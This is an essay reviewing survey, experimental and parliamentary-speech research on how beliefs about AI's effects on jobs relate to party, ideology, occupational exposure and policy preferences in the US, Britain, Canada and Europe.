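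The policies follow fairly naturally from the beliefs. Training is worth paying for if AI makes trained workers more valuable. But if AI replaces whoever does the job, training may only prepare people for the next job it takes over, and slowing job losses makes more sense. Borwein and colleagues describe this as a choice between delaying job loss and helping workers adapt.

It is harder to say which package is left-wing. A tax on companies that replace workers with machines favours labour over business, which would count as left-wing on the economic scale, while immigration restrictions usually appeal to the right. Substituters tend to support both, so their Republican lean in 2023 may have had more to do with immigration than with views about markets. In Britain a year later, the left worried more about AI and jobs. The American study used party and the British one used the economic scale,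 so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that fear of replacement is inherently left-wing or right-wing.

### The same fear can lead to different policies

The 2023 survey also asked people to rate possible government responses from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). Magistro and co-authors report the averages in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Coming AI Backlash*. Retraining had the most support, averaging about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending, which Republicans supported much less. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2.

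Retraining is popular in both parties, but it wasn't Republicans' first choice. They rated immigration restrictions at 4.0, trade restrictions at 3.5, and retraining at about 3.5. The article's own figures therefore contradict its statement that respondents of every party ranked retraining first.

Republicans' high score for immigration restrictions may also have little to do with AI, since many would have wanted less immigration anyway. Everyone who rated the policies had just read about either AI or offshoring (the movement of jobs abroad), so the averages don't show how Republicans would have answered without reading about any threat to jobs.

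This also makes it harder to interpret the link between belief type and policy support. Suppose Republicans rate immigration restrictions at 4.0 and Democrats at 2.8, whatever they think of AI. If 60% of Substituters and 40% of Complementers are Republicans, and the rest are Democrats, Substituters will average 3.52 and Complementers 3.28. Belief type would then correlate with support for immigration restrictions even though beliefs about AI have no effect on it. Comparing Substituters and Complementers within the same party would remove this problem.

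It is uncertain more generally how far beliefs of this kind shape policy views. *When and Why Beliefs About the Causes of a Policy Problem Predict Policy Support* (2026) describes the existing results as contradictory. Party may be part of the reason, since Republicans and Democrats can blame different people for the same threat. *The Coming AI Backlash* cites research by the political scientist Nicole Wu, in which telling Americans that robots threaten jobs made Republicans more hostile to immigrants and turned Democrats against trade.

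The fear that machines will replace workers can even become a reason to support automation. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024), in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, note that Quebec's Parti Québécois proposed using automation and robots instead of immigrant workers. This might appeal to voters who want fewer immigrants and think machines replace people.

### AI compared with offshoring

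The same survey included an experiment that holds some of these beliefs constant. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) told people what would happen to jobs and prices and asked how they felt about it. This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe something as a set of features, vary the features at random, and estimate how much each one affects people's answers.

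In one of the 81 scenarios, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated 25% of factory jobs and created 25% more data science jobs. In another, prices and factory jobs stayed the same but customer service jobs fell by 25%. Each person was randomly assigned to see either four scenarios about AI or four about offshoring.

With about 6,000 people, that makes 24,000 ratings, or roughly 300 per scenario. The researchers don't need to compare scenarios one by one, because they can pool them:

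effect of a price cut = average support in scenarios with the cut − average support in scenarios without it.

Because the features vary independently, scenarios with and without a price cut have the same job gains and losses on average. Apart from chance, any difference in support between them must come from the price cut.

People were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs, even though in the same survey they ranked losing jobs to AI above every other concern about the technology, including military use. They may be willing to accept some job loss in return for cheaper goods. The survey took place in late 2023, soon after a period of high inflation, so prices may have mattered more than usual. If the result holds at other times, opposition to AI will depend partly on whether companies pass their savings on to customers.

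*Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* found that respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans became more sceptical when it threatened jobs.

That party difference appeared even though supporters of both parties read about the same effects. Outside an experiment, Democrats might be keener on AI because they expect fewer job losses, but here the scenario specified how many jobs would go. Something other than the stated job losses and prices must therefore explain the difference. Supporters of the two parties may have differed in how much they cared about the workers concerned or trusted technology companies. They may also have filled in details that the scenarios left out, such as wages, or not believed the numbers.

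### What politicians believe

Voters' theories matter more if politicians share or respond to them. In *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and applied latent class analysis to both groups.

The politicians most often thought of technology as complementing workers and preferred long-term policies, while citizens were more likely to think it replaces workers and to want protection from short-term harm. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in background between the two groups.

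These results make it less likely that Canadians copied their beliefs from local politicians, though they could still have taken them from national leaders or the media. They also suggest that a party could win support by promising to protect existing jobs, since many voters want this and many local politicians prefer other policies.

Politicians were more doubtful about technology's economic benefits in places with high exposure to earlier automation. Seeing the effects of automation locally may have changed their minds. Such places may also elect different kinds of politicians or have other economic problems, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

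Among local officials in the United States, Democrats already supported AI regulation more than Republicans did before AI became a major political issue. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Many felt poorly informed about AI. The policymakers expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also benefits for innovation and infrastructure.

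Beliefs about jobs do not easily explain the parties' positions on regulation. Among the public in 2023, Substituters leaned Republican and favoured heavy regulation. If fear of replacement divided the parties over regulation, Republican officials should have supported it more than Democratic officials, but they did not. Officials may think differently from their voters, as they do in Canada. Democrats probably also supported regulation for reasons that had little to do with jobs, such as concern about discrimination or a general belief that government should oversee business.

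### Which comes first, the belief or the party?

Borwein and colleagues conclude that divisions over AI already exist and that politicians could easily exploit them. The survey supports the claim that beliefs about AI were correlated with party support in 2023. This could be because beliefs about AI influence which party people support, because people adopt their party's beliefs, or because something else, such as education, influences both.

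More recent figures help to choose between them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) records what effect Americans expected AI to have over the next ten years. In June and July 2026, 66% of Democrats expected it to be bad for employment and jobs, against 50% of Republicans. In February and March, 45% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans expected it to harm the economy. In 2023, by contrast, Republicans leaned towards the pessimistic type.

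Differences between the questions could account for some of the change. A belief type combines answers about wages, prices and replacement, while the Annenberg question is about jobs in general. But the 2026 gap over jobs is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 7, and it runs in the opposite direction from the earlier lean, so the parties have most likely changed places.

If so, it is much more likely that people stayed with their party and changed their minds about AI than that their beliefs about AI drove their choice of party. For that to happen, people who feared replacement would have had to leave the Republicans for the Democrats in large numbers, and optimists would have had to go the other way, in less than three years. Few Americans change party that quickly for any reason.

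Education can't easily explain the reversal either, although it may explain some of the 2023 pattern. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI often at work (30.1% against 25% in early 2026), and *The Politics of AI* finds that this gap is not significant after controlling for education. People who use AI as a tool might see it as a complement to their skills, which would have made Democrats more optimistic. But Democrats still used AI more in 2026, when they had become the more pessimistic party.

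Party influence is therefore the strongest remaining explanation. A Republican president who promotes AI took office between the two surveys, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. AI also became far more capable over the same period, and Democrats may have reacted to that or to news of layoffs. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro says attitudes to AI are "still very malleable". If that is right, the alignment the team found in 2023 is weak evidence about which party will end up opposing AI, though it is better evidence that people readily connect AI to their existing politics.

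### What a tracking study could show

Magistro, Borwein and R. Michael Alvarez plan to track these beliefs over 18 months. With funding from the Russell Sage Foundation, they will run four rounds of a four-minute YouGov survey, each with 2,000 Americans. They will examine how beliefs change as AI spreads, whether the changes differ by party and by exposure to AI at work, and whether support for policies changes along with beliefs.

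Even the first round will show whether Substituters still lean Republican if it repeats the 2023 questions, without the wording differences that complicate the comparison with Annenberg's figures.

Later survey rounds will show large shifts in the party gap, but small shifts will be hard to detect. With 800 Democrats and 800 Republicans in each round, the margin of error on a change in the gap from one round to the next is about 7 percentage points before weighting.

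The researchers could look at the order of events only if YouGov interviews the same people each time. If Republicans who are Substituters in the first round are unusually likely to leave the party later, beliefs are influencing party choice. If they stay Republican and become Complementers after their leaders promote AI, party is influencing beliefs.

The second pattern would be much easier to find. If 5% of respondents changed party over the 18 months, that would be only 100 people across four belief types. Local layoffs could also change someone's beliefs and politics together, although the planned questions about occupation and perceived job risk would help identify such cases.

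Re-interviewing people also makes estimates of change more precise. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, which were four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by about 12 points. The margin of error for that change was 4.8 points when Annenberg compared the two full samples and about 3.6 points when it tracked the same individuals.

Many people's answers changed even when the average hardly did. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. But the correlation between people's answers to that question in the two surveys was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. Presumably some people had reconsidered, while others had no firm opinion and picked a nearby answer each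 time. People in a tracking study will therefore move between Substituter and Complementer even if none of them has changed their mind. Four rounds help because a real change of mind should last into the next round, while a careless answer usually won't.

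## Job exposure and personal use of AI

People's jobs can give them a reason to welcome or fear AI that has little to do with their politics. A right-wing translator may lose work to software, while a left-wing programmer may earn more by using it. If AI mostly threatened the jobs of people on the left, their job concerns would reinforce their ideology and the left-right gap would grow. If it threatened both sides equally, those concerns would divide opinion within each side without widening the gap between them. Workers may also change their politics because of how they expect AI to affect them.

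### Industrial robots, redistribution and the radical right

Research on earlier automation has produced two seemingly conflicting results. Most studies find that workers at greater risk from technology are more supportive of redistribution or unemployment benefits, according to the literature review in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). The usual explanation is that people who might lose their jobs have more to gain from the insurance a generous welfare state provides.

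Workers at risk from automation have often turned to the radical right, although left-wing parties ought to benefit. Im, Mayer and colleagues found this pattern in 11 Western European countries in *The “losers of automation”*. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that Stanig and colleagues found exposed workers more likely to support both the radical left and the radical right, with a stronger effect for the right.

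Both results can be true because people can support redistribution without voting for the left. Suppose 100 factory workers face new robots, and 10 come to support redistribution. Five of the 10 already vote for the left and continue to. The other five switch from a mainstream right-wing party to a radical one that promises to protect their jobs. A study of attitudes would show a ten-point rise in support for redistribution, and a study of voting would show a five-point rise for the radical right, even though nobody has moved between left and right. Something like this may have happened in Western Europe. IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, notes in its summary of research by Im and colleagues that the radical right gained largely at the expense of the mainstream right.

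In a study of six advanced economies, *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, Buzzelli (2023) found that people who lose from automation tend to blame migrants for their material worries. They may therefore see a party that promises less immigration as a better answer than one that promises higher benefits.

Benefits also can't replace everything that a job provides. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, expresses this as a formula for the guaranteed income, T*, at which someone would willingly stop working:

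T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α.

M is the person's pay, N_W is the purpose, companionship and status they get from the job, N_NW is what they would have of these without it, and α converts the difference into money. If someone earns £30,000 and the difference is worth £5,000 to them, a benefit that replaces their whole salary still leaves them £5,000 worse off. In Jacobs's survey of four countries, a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. The offer was hypothetical, but the result suggests why welfare spending might not win back voters who have lost status.

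Party support also varies with whose job a person is worried about. Arntz and Blesse (2024) found that a majority of people saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Across 15 European countries, people who feared for their own jobs were more likely to support left-wing parties and less likely to support the populist right. People who worried about workers in general were more likely to support the populist right.

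These are correlations, and experiments give weaker results. Haslberger and colleagues describe several studies in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted. In a Spanish experiment, such information raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Part of the link between having a job at risk of automation and supporting redistribution may therefore come from the kind of people who hold those jobs.

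### How researchers estimate exposure

Surveys rarely record how automation has affected each worker, so researchers score occupations and give every respondent the score for their job. The best-known scores for earlier automation, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimate the probability that computers could take over an occupation. Accounts clerks and telemarketers score high, and computer engineers score low.

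Scores for AI often start from the abilities that a job requires. Researchers judge how closely each ability relates to what AI can do, then average these judgments, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in the job:

exposure = Σ (importance of ability × AI's relation to ability) / Σ (importance of ability).

Suppose there are only two abilities, and AI's relatedness is rated 0.9 for reading and 0.2 for manual dexterity. A lawyer, for whom reading has an importance of 5 and dexterity 1, gets a score of 0.78. A roofer with the opposite weights gets 0.32. Other researchers rate tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take, or compare the wording of patents with job descriptions.

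None of these methods shows whether AI will replace the lawyer or make the lawyer more productive. Robots have mostly affected middle-income jobs, while exposure to AI rises with pay, at least in Britain. So a finding that workers exposed to robots want more redistribution may not apply to workers exposed to AI.

People may not agree with researchers about how exposed their job is to AI. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 10% of people in Britain expected to gain from AI at work and 24% expected to lose. The two groups had similar views on redistribution but differed over training and immigration. Occupational exposure scores didn't explain these political differences.

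### AI exposure in Western Europe

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI reverses the politics of automation. Lall combined observational data from Western Europe with original experiments. People in occupations more exposed to AI supported redistribution, the left and the populist right less, and the mainstream right more. Lall groups the populist right with the left because it has become more favourable to welfare spending. The paper cites ability-based scores of AI exposure by Felten, Raj and Seamans.

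The argument depends on what exposed workers expect. Many expect AI to make them more productive and raise their pay, so they have less to gain from redistribution and more to lose from the taxes that fund it. An earlier version, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made the argument conditional on expected wage gains exceeding expected losses from replacement. The 2026 version adds the condition that the risk of losing the job must not rise in proportion to the gain in income.

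An invented example shows why the addition matters. A worker earns €40,000, would receive €20,000 in benefits if unemployed, and has a 4% chance of losing the job. Expected income is

0.96 × 40,000 + 0.04 × 20,000 = €39,200.

If AI raises the salary to €44,000 and the chance of losing the job to 6%, expected income rises to €42,560. If the chance of losing the job rises to 20% instead, expected income stays at €39,200. But in the second case the worker is five times as likely to lose the job as before, and would lose €24,000 a year instead of €20,000, so anyone who dislikes risk will want better unemployment benefits than before. Support for the welfare state can therefore grow even when people expect AI to leave them no poorer on average.

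Before ChatGPT, workers had some reason for optimism about AI. Dias da Silva, Jimeno and colleagues (2023), in *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*, found that in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment on average, especially those with more young and skilled workers. Generative AI can do more of the tasks in those jobs than the AI of 2019 could, so these findings are weak evidence about future employment.

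Unlike Lall, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports a positive association between AI exposure and support for the radical right. It uses patent-based exposure scores and data from 26 countries in three rounds of the European Social Survey, the last of which finished in 2022. It covers more countries than Lall does, and its patent-based scores may be high for different jobs. It isn't clear whether AI exposure helps or hurts the radical right, and it won't be until someone applies both kinds of score to the same voters.

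The link with redistribution could also arise because exposed workers tend to be well paid, and well-paid people tend to oppose redistribution anyway. Comparing workers with the same income helps, but lawyers and nurses on the same salary could still have chosen their professions partly because of their values. Following the same workers over time would be a better test. Inglese (2025) designs such a test in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, using 29 waves of the British Election Study's internet panel from 2017 to 2024, AI exposure scores and monthly data on job vacancies. The hypothesis, roughly the reverse of Lall's, is that people become more left-wing, more supportive of redistribution and more likely to back parties outside the mainstream when AI threatens their chances of finding work.

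### Workers who expect AI to replace them

Jacobs asked workers directly how likely AI was to replace them within ten years. The polling organisation More in Common carried out the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, but only the British respondents answered the questions on economic ideology. Jacobs's economic scale averages four items on redistribution and regulating companies.

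Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. The table gives the results for 1,498 British workers in standard deviations, a unit that makes different scales comparable. Negative figures mean a shift to the left. The middle column shows how economic views change with each standard-deviation increase in expected replacement, after controlling for factors such as age, education and income. The last column does the same for the worry that AI will harm the number and quality of jobs in the respondent's industry. An asterisk marks shifts significant at the 5% level.

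| What the worker values most | Average economic position | Shift if expecting own replacement | Shift if expecting harm to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.13* |
| Purpose and learning | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.14* |
| Community at work | 0.07 | −0.12* | −0.07 |
| Status | 0.11 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

Workers who value community are further left if they expect AI to replace them. The estimate for status-driven workers is slightly larger but less certain, because there are fewer of them. The figures suggest a modest leftward lean among worried workers in general, not just these two types. The difference between the community and pay groups is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be due to chance. The types that seem not to respond in the middle column also show larger shifts in the last one.

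Workers can also expect AI to replace them without fearing it. Among workers in the four countries who expected AI to take their job, 54% of those driven by status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. Some of the status-driven workers may expect to move to a better job, which would give them little reason to want more redistribution.

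Jacobs and Lall can both be right, because Lall studies what AI could do in a person's occupation and Jacobs studies what people think it will do to them. An exposed accountant who expects a raise may lean right, while one who expects to be replaced may lean left. If optimists outnumber pessimists in exposed jobs, exposure will correlate with right-wing views on average, even though the pessimists lean left.

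Ideology may also influence whether people expect to be replaced. Someone who already believes that management will always try to get the better of employees has good reason to expect management to replace them with software. Jacobs's survey can't show whether the expectation changed people's politics or their politics shaped the expectation. It also found no significant link between expecting replacement and voting for right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups of workers, so the earlier pattern with robots hadn't clearly reappeared.

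### When risk changes the effect of ideology

A statistical interaction occurs when the effect of one characteristic depends on another. Jacobs's results contain a simple example. Among British manual and service workers, each standard deviation of expected replacement goes with economic views 0.06 further right, which is indistinguishable from no change. For white-collar workers, the interaction adds −0.20, so their shift is

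0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14,

or to the left. A single average for all workers would hide this difference.

The same idea can test whether people's jobs weaken their ideology. Right-wing people generally support redistribution less than left-wing people do. But a right-wing worker in a precarious job may start to see its advantages, so support should fall less steeply from left to right among workers at high risk. In general form,

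support = a + b × ideology + c × risk + d × (ideology × risk),

and the slope of ideology is b + d × risk. Because ideology runs from left to right, b is negative. If d is positive, the slope gets flatter as risk rises.

Urbina (2024), in *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, tested this with the Frey and Osborne scores and about 23,600 respondents to the 2016 European Social Survey. Urbina split each person's risk into their country's average, their industry's difference from that average, and their job's difference from their industry. For redistribution, b was −0.25, and the interactions with ideology were all significant, at 0.30 for country risk, 0.13 for industry risk and 0.08 for individual risk.

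In a country with an average risk of 0.53, the slope for a worker with typical risk is −0.25 + 0.30 × 0.53, or about −0.09. The slope is −0.12 for a worker whose job is 0.4 safer than the industry average and −0.06 for one whose job is 0.4 riskier. Ideology therefore makes about half as much difference for the worker in the riskier job as for the one in the safer job.

Automation risk had no significant effect on support for redistribution overall. The narrower left-right gap among at-risk workers must therefore come from both sides, with at-risk workers more supportive than those in safe jobs on the right, and less supportive on the left. The desire for insurance against job loss explains the difference on the right but not on the left.

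The left-right label may be less closely linked to views on redistribution among people in riskier jobs, who often have less education. This explanation fits both ends better. Urbina controlled for education, but that only accounts for differences in average support between education levels. To rule out this explanation, the model would also have to let the association between ideology and support vary with education. The large country figure has a similar weakness, because the labels are less closely linked to views on redistribution in some post-communist countries than in Western Europe.

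The evidence is weaker for other attitudes. For views about whether benefits reduce poverty and inequality, only the individual interaction (0.03) was significant. For a basic income, the country interaction was large, but the individual interaction (0.04) was only marginally significant. The data therefore support the hypothesis for redistribution, but only partly for welfare more broadly. They also reflect the computers of 2016 and rely on the Frey and Osborne scores, which rate many clerical jobs as at high risk of automation and most professional jobs as at low risk.

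### What happens when people try ChatGPT

Occupational scores and expectations are indirect ways to study experience of AI. Haslberger and colleagues, led from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, studied it directly with an experiment. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain through YouGov and gave them three tasks: improving a rude email about a workplace dispute, assessing two opposing texts on a universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards, they asked everyone about AI, their jobs and politics.

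| Question | Without ChatGPT | Effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |
| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points |
| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace me | 19% | −3 points (not significant) |
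| Government should ensure training opportunities (1 to 5) | 4.13 | +0.21 |
| Government should ensure a job for everyone (1 to 5) | 3.82 | +0.14 (marginal) |
| Government should support the unemployed (1 to 5) | 4.03 | +0.13 (marginal) |
| Own position from left to right (0 to 10) | 4.56 | −0.33 |

People who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI and placed themselves further left. They didn't become more afraid for their own jobs, so wanting insurance against job loss doesn't explain the shift left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people saw how useful the technology was, expected to benefit, and wanted the government to help those who wouldn't. Political scientists call this concern for society as a whole "sociotropic".

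The shift to the left is small, about 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.06 to −0.59. The researchers doubt that anyone's ideology really changed. They asked about left-right ideology after the questions on jobs, benefits and training, so people who had just supported more government help may have described themselves as more left-wing to match. The abstract of the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), emphasises support for training and similar policies and does not mention the shift.

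The second task could also explain the shift to the left. Both groups read about a universal basic income, but only one had ChatGPT to help judge the arguments. If ChatGPT's answers favoured basic income, or just made the case for it more persuasively, they could have moved people left even if nobody thought about AI and work. Repeating the experiment with a task about gardening would test this.

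Most of the shift came from people outside professional and managerial jobs. People without a degree moved 0.62 points to the left and graduates moved 0.25, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant. This is nearly the reverse of Jacobs's result, in which it was white-collar workers who leaned left if they expected replacement. The two studies measure different experiences, since few people in the experiment felt threatened.

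Two thirds of the sample were men, and everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account, so people who had avoided AI might have reacted differently. In another experiment, Manschein (2023) let 199 people talk freely to ChatGPT, showed 226 a video about generative AI and compared both groups with 327 people who did neither. Support for redistribution didn't change, while some populist attitudes increased. The evidence that using AI makes people like it more seems stronger than the evidence that it makes them left-wing.

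*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the American think tank EIG, reports that workers who don't use AI are 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs, while party makes little difference. Some of that gap must come from worried people avoiding AI, so the effect of using it is probably smaller than 31 points.

The good impression may not last either. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) cautions that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. Participants in the experiment used a helpful tool for half an hour, and no employer was deciding whether to keep them on.

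### Which forces would widen the gap

Lall and Jacobs seem to point in opposite directions on redistribution, but both patterns would widen the gap over AI. The right would become more optimistic about AI if people who expect to gain from it moved right, and the left would become more worried if people who expect to lose moved left. In both cases the gap would widen through sorting, because people would be changing their politics rather than their views of AI.

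The effect would probably be modest. About 70% of the British workers in Jacobs's survey had white-collar jobs, so the average correlation between expected replacement and economic views is around −0.08. If both follow a bell curve, this would make the most left-wing third about 7 points more likely than the most right-wing third to have an above-average expectation of replacement. Some of that gap must already exist for reasons unrelated to AI. And since the expected winners and losers studied by Green and colleagues had similar views on redistribution, there was little sign that AI had started to sort people in Britain along the economic scale. Mass white-collar layoffs could change this, because they would affect many people who now have reason to oppose redistribution.

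The radical right could work against this sorting. If it attracts worried workers who would otherwise vote for the left, worry on the right rises and the party gap in Britain narrows. If its recruits come mainly from the mainstream right, as they did with earlier automation, the gap between the two blocs stays the same and a new gap opens within the right. A weaker link between ideology and opinion among workers at risk would also bring left and right closer, though on how much to compensate people who lose their jobs rather than on whether AI is a good thing.

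Wider use of AI should reduce worry on both the left and the right, so it should narrow the gap between them only slightly. Suppose using AI makes people 10 percentage points less likely to be worried, and over the next few years the share of users rises by 40 points on the left and 30 on the right. Worry then falls by 4 points on the left and 3 on the right, and the gap narrows by one point. Wider use would narrow the gap much further only if the left took up AI far faster than the right, or warmed to it far more after trying it. The St. Gallen experiment can't show whether the left warms to it more, because it recorded participants' politics only after they had used ChatGPT.

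## What parties say about AI and work

Voters can adopt their party's view of AI only if the party has one, repeats it often enough for them to notice, and disagrees with its rivals. For most of the past decade, parties said little about new technology of any kind.

### Why parties avoid new technology

Parties like to campaign on issues where voters already trust them, which political scientists call issue ownership. Conservatives often own crime, for example, and social democrats often own health care. Digital technology had no obvious owner in the 2010s. König and Wenzelburger (2019), in *Why parties take up digitization in their manifestos*, studied eight Western European countries between 2010 and 2018. Digitization was a marginal election issue, so a party that committed to it risked neglecting what voters cared about more. Parties gave it more space if they had a record on it in government,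 had more to lose from the status quo, and could fit it into their programme. Siewert and König (2019) likewise saw few incentives for parties to commit to the topic in German state elections.

According to IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, the effects of automation at work are slow and sometimes imperceptible, which makes it hard for parties to mobilise voters around them. An insurer that stops replacing clerks who retire, for example, attracts far less notice than a factory that closes.

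AI was still a minor issue in the 2024 European elections. Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach analysed party manifestos from Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland and interviewed members of the European Parliament. They found that left-leaning parties focused on regulation and effects on society, while right-leaning parties emphasised economic opportunities (CAIS, *New Issue, Old Topics?*, 2025). Both sides supported general principles such as transparency. Hunter's *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets* (2026) analysed statements by politicians in wealthy countries between 2016 and 2025 and found that ideology affected both their concern about job losses and their support for regulation to protect workers.

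### Finding and coding the speeches

Chueri and Törnberg (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Twenty of the parliaments are European, and the rest include those of the United States, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

Very few of these speeches concern AI and work, so the researchers searched in two stages. They first used lists of AI and automation terms in many languages to pick out 19,411 speeches. They kept the lists broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify each speech, and it identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. The connection was direct in 3,076 of them, such as a claim about jobs, wages or surveillance of staff, and looser in the rest,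 for example through productivity.

The language model also recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and up to two responses that the speaker proposed. The researchers didn't tell the model the speaker's party family (a group of parties in different countries with similar programmes), whether the party was in government, or what they expected to find. But a speaker who says "we in the Labour Party" reveals their party. If the model relied on stereotypes about parties in doubtful cases, the measured differences between party families would be too large.

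To check the coding, the lead human coder labelled 538 speeches. The model agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.947, which implies that the coders would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance alone. The model's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both wrong and missed labels, was 0.893 for threats and opportunities and 0.878 for responses.

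A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult to code. Kappa for relevance fell to 0.679, but the F1 scores held up better, at 0.891 for threats and opportunities and 0.828 for responses. The coding therefore seems reliable enough for comparing broad groups of parties, but less so for placing a single party based on a handful of speeches.

### Comparing party families

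A simple average for each party family could mislead. If most green speeches came from countries where every party worries about AI, greens would look more worried than they are. Chueri and Törnberg therefore used a multilevel model, which separates a party family's position from the habits of particular countries and parties. They grouped the speeches by country, party and year. For each group i, they counted the speeches nᵢ that took a clear position and the number yᵢ that contained, say, a threat. The model is

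yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = α + δ(year) + γ(party family) + u(country) + v(party).

The first line treats yᵢ like the number of heads in nᵢ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pᵢ. The second line builds that probability from an overall level α and adjustments for the year, party family, country and individual party. It uses the logarithm of the odds to keep pᵢ between 0 and 1.

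The country and party adjustments are random intercepts, modelled as scattered around zero, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If a small party gave only two speeches on AI and work and both described a threat, its estimate would be closer to the rest of its party family than those two speeches alone would suggest. This pull would weaken as more speeches were added.

The estimates describe party families across all 33 countries, so they don't show how far apart the parties are in Europe alone. But leaving out Singapore and Taiwan, whose parliaments discussed AI and work the most, didn't change the pattern.

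### Threat or opportunity

Party families discuss AI and work about equally often, so none of them yet owns the issue. They differ much more in what they say about it.

| Party family | View of AI and work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
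| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity at similar rates | Enablement and investment |
| Christian democrats, liberals and conservatives | Opportunity in roughly 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |
| Radical right | Opportunity about as often as the mainstream right, threat slightly more often | Enablement and investment |

The percentages cover only speeches with a clear view of AI's effects, and they can add up to more than 100 because a speech can describe both a threat and an opportunity.

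Even the third of right-wing speeches that describe a threat may not express much worry about workers. Chueri and Törnberg used software to group the speeches by topic and found that 53.1% of the threat content concerned lost jobs and incomes, and 19.5% concerned control over workers. But another 14.8% was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is usually an argument for adopting AI faster. If these warnings come mainly from the right, the party families are further apart over workers than the table suggests.

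Speeches also reflect national circumstances. Speakers in Spain, Italy and Belgium are among those who most often describe threats, while those in Germany focus much more on opportunities. Yet in YouGov's 2025 poll, more Spaniards had a positive view of AI than a negative one, so parliamentary debate isn't a reliable guide to public opinion.

### What parties want to do

Speakers who see AI as a threat mostly propose regulation, while those who see it as an opportunity overwhelmingly propose enablement, meaning measures that help companies and public services adopt AI. The next table shows how often each response came up across all parties.

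| Response | Share of mentions | Examples | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker consultation, limits on surveillance, robot taxes | Copyright, the media and creative work (36.1%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy | Reskilling employees (45.6%) |
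| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | Income support (64.0%) |

Research on automation and voters has concentrated on redistribution and unemployment benefits, but parliaments hardly mention these in connection with AI. Compensation came up only 125 times, mostly on the left. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced a large and stable group of losers for parties to compensate. If so, mass layoffs could quickly make the subject more prominent.

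The categories for regulation and enablement are both broad. A party can score high on regulation by defending musicians' copyright without proposing anything for warehouse workers. Only 13% of regulation mentions concerned platform work, human oversight or algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Another 23.7% concerned regulation compatible with innovation, which many on the right would accept. Enablement includes a lot of public investment, which appeals to much of the left. The researchers used these narrower topic groups only to help interpret the results and didn't validate them as they did the main categories.

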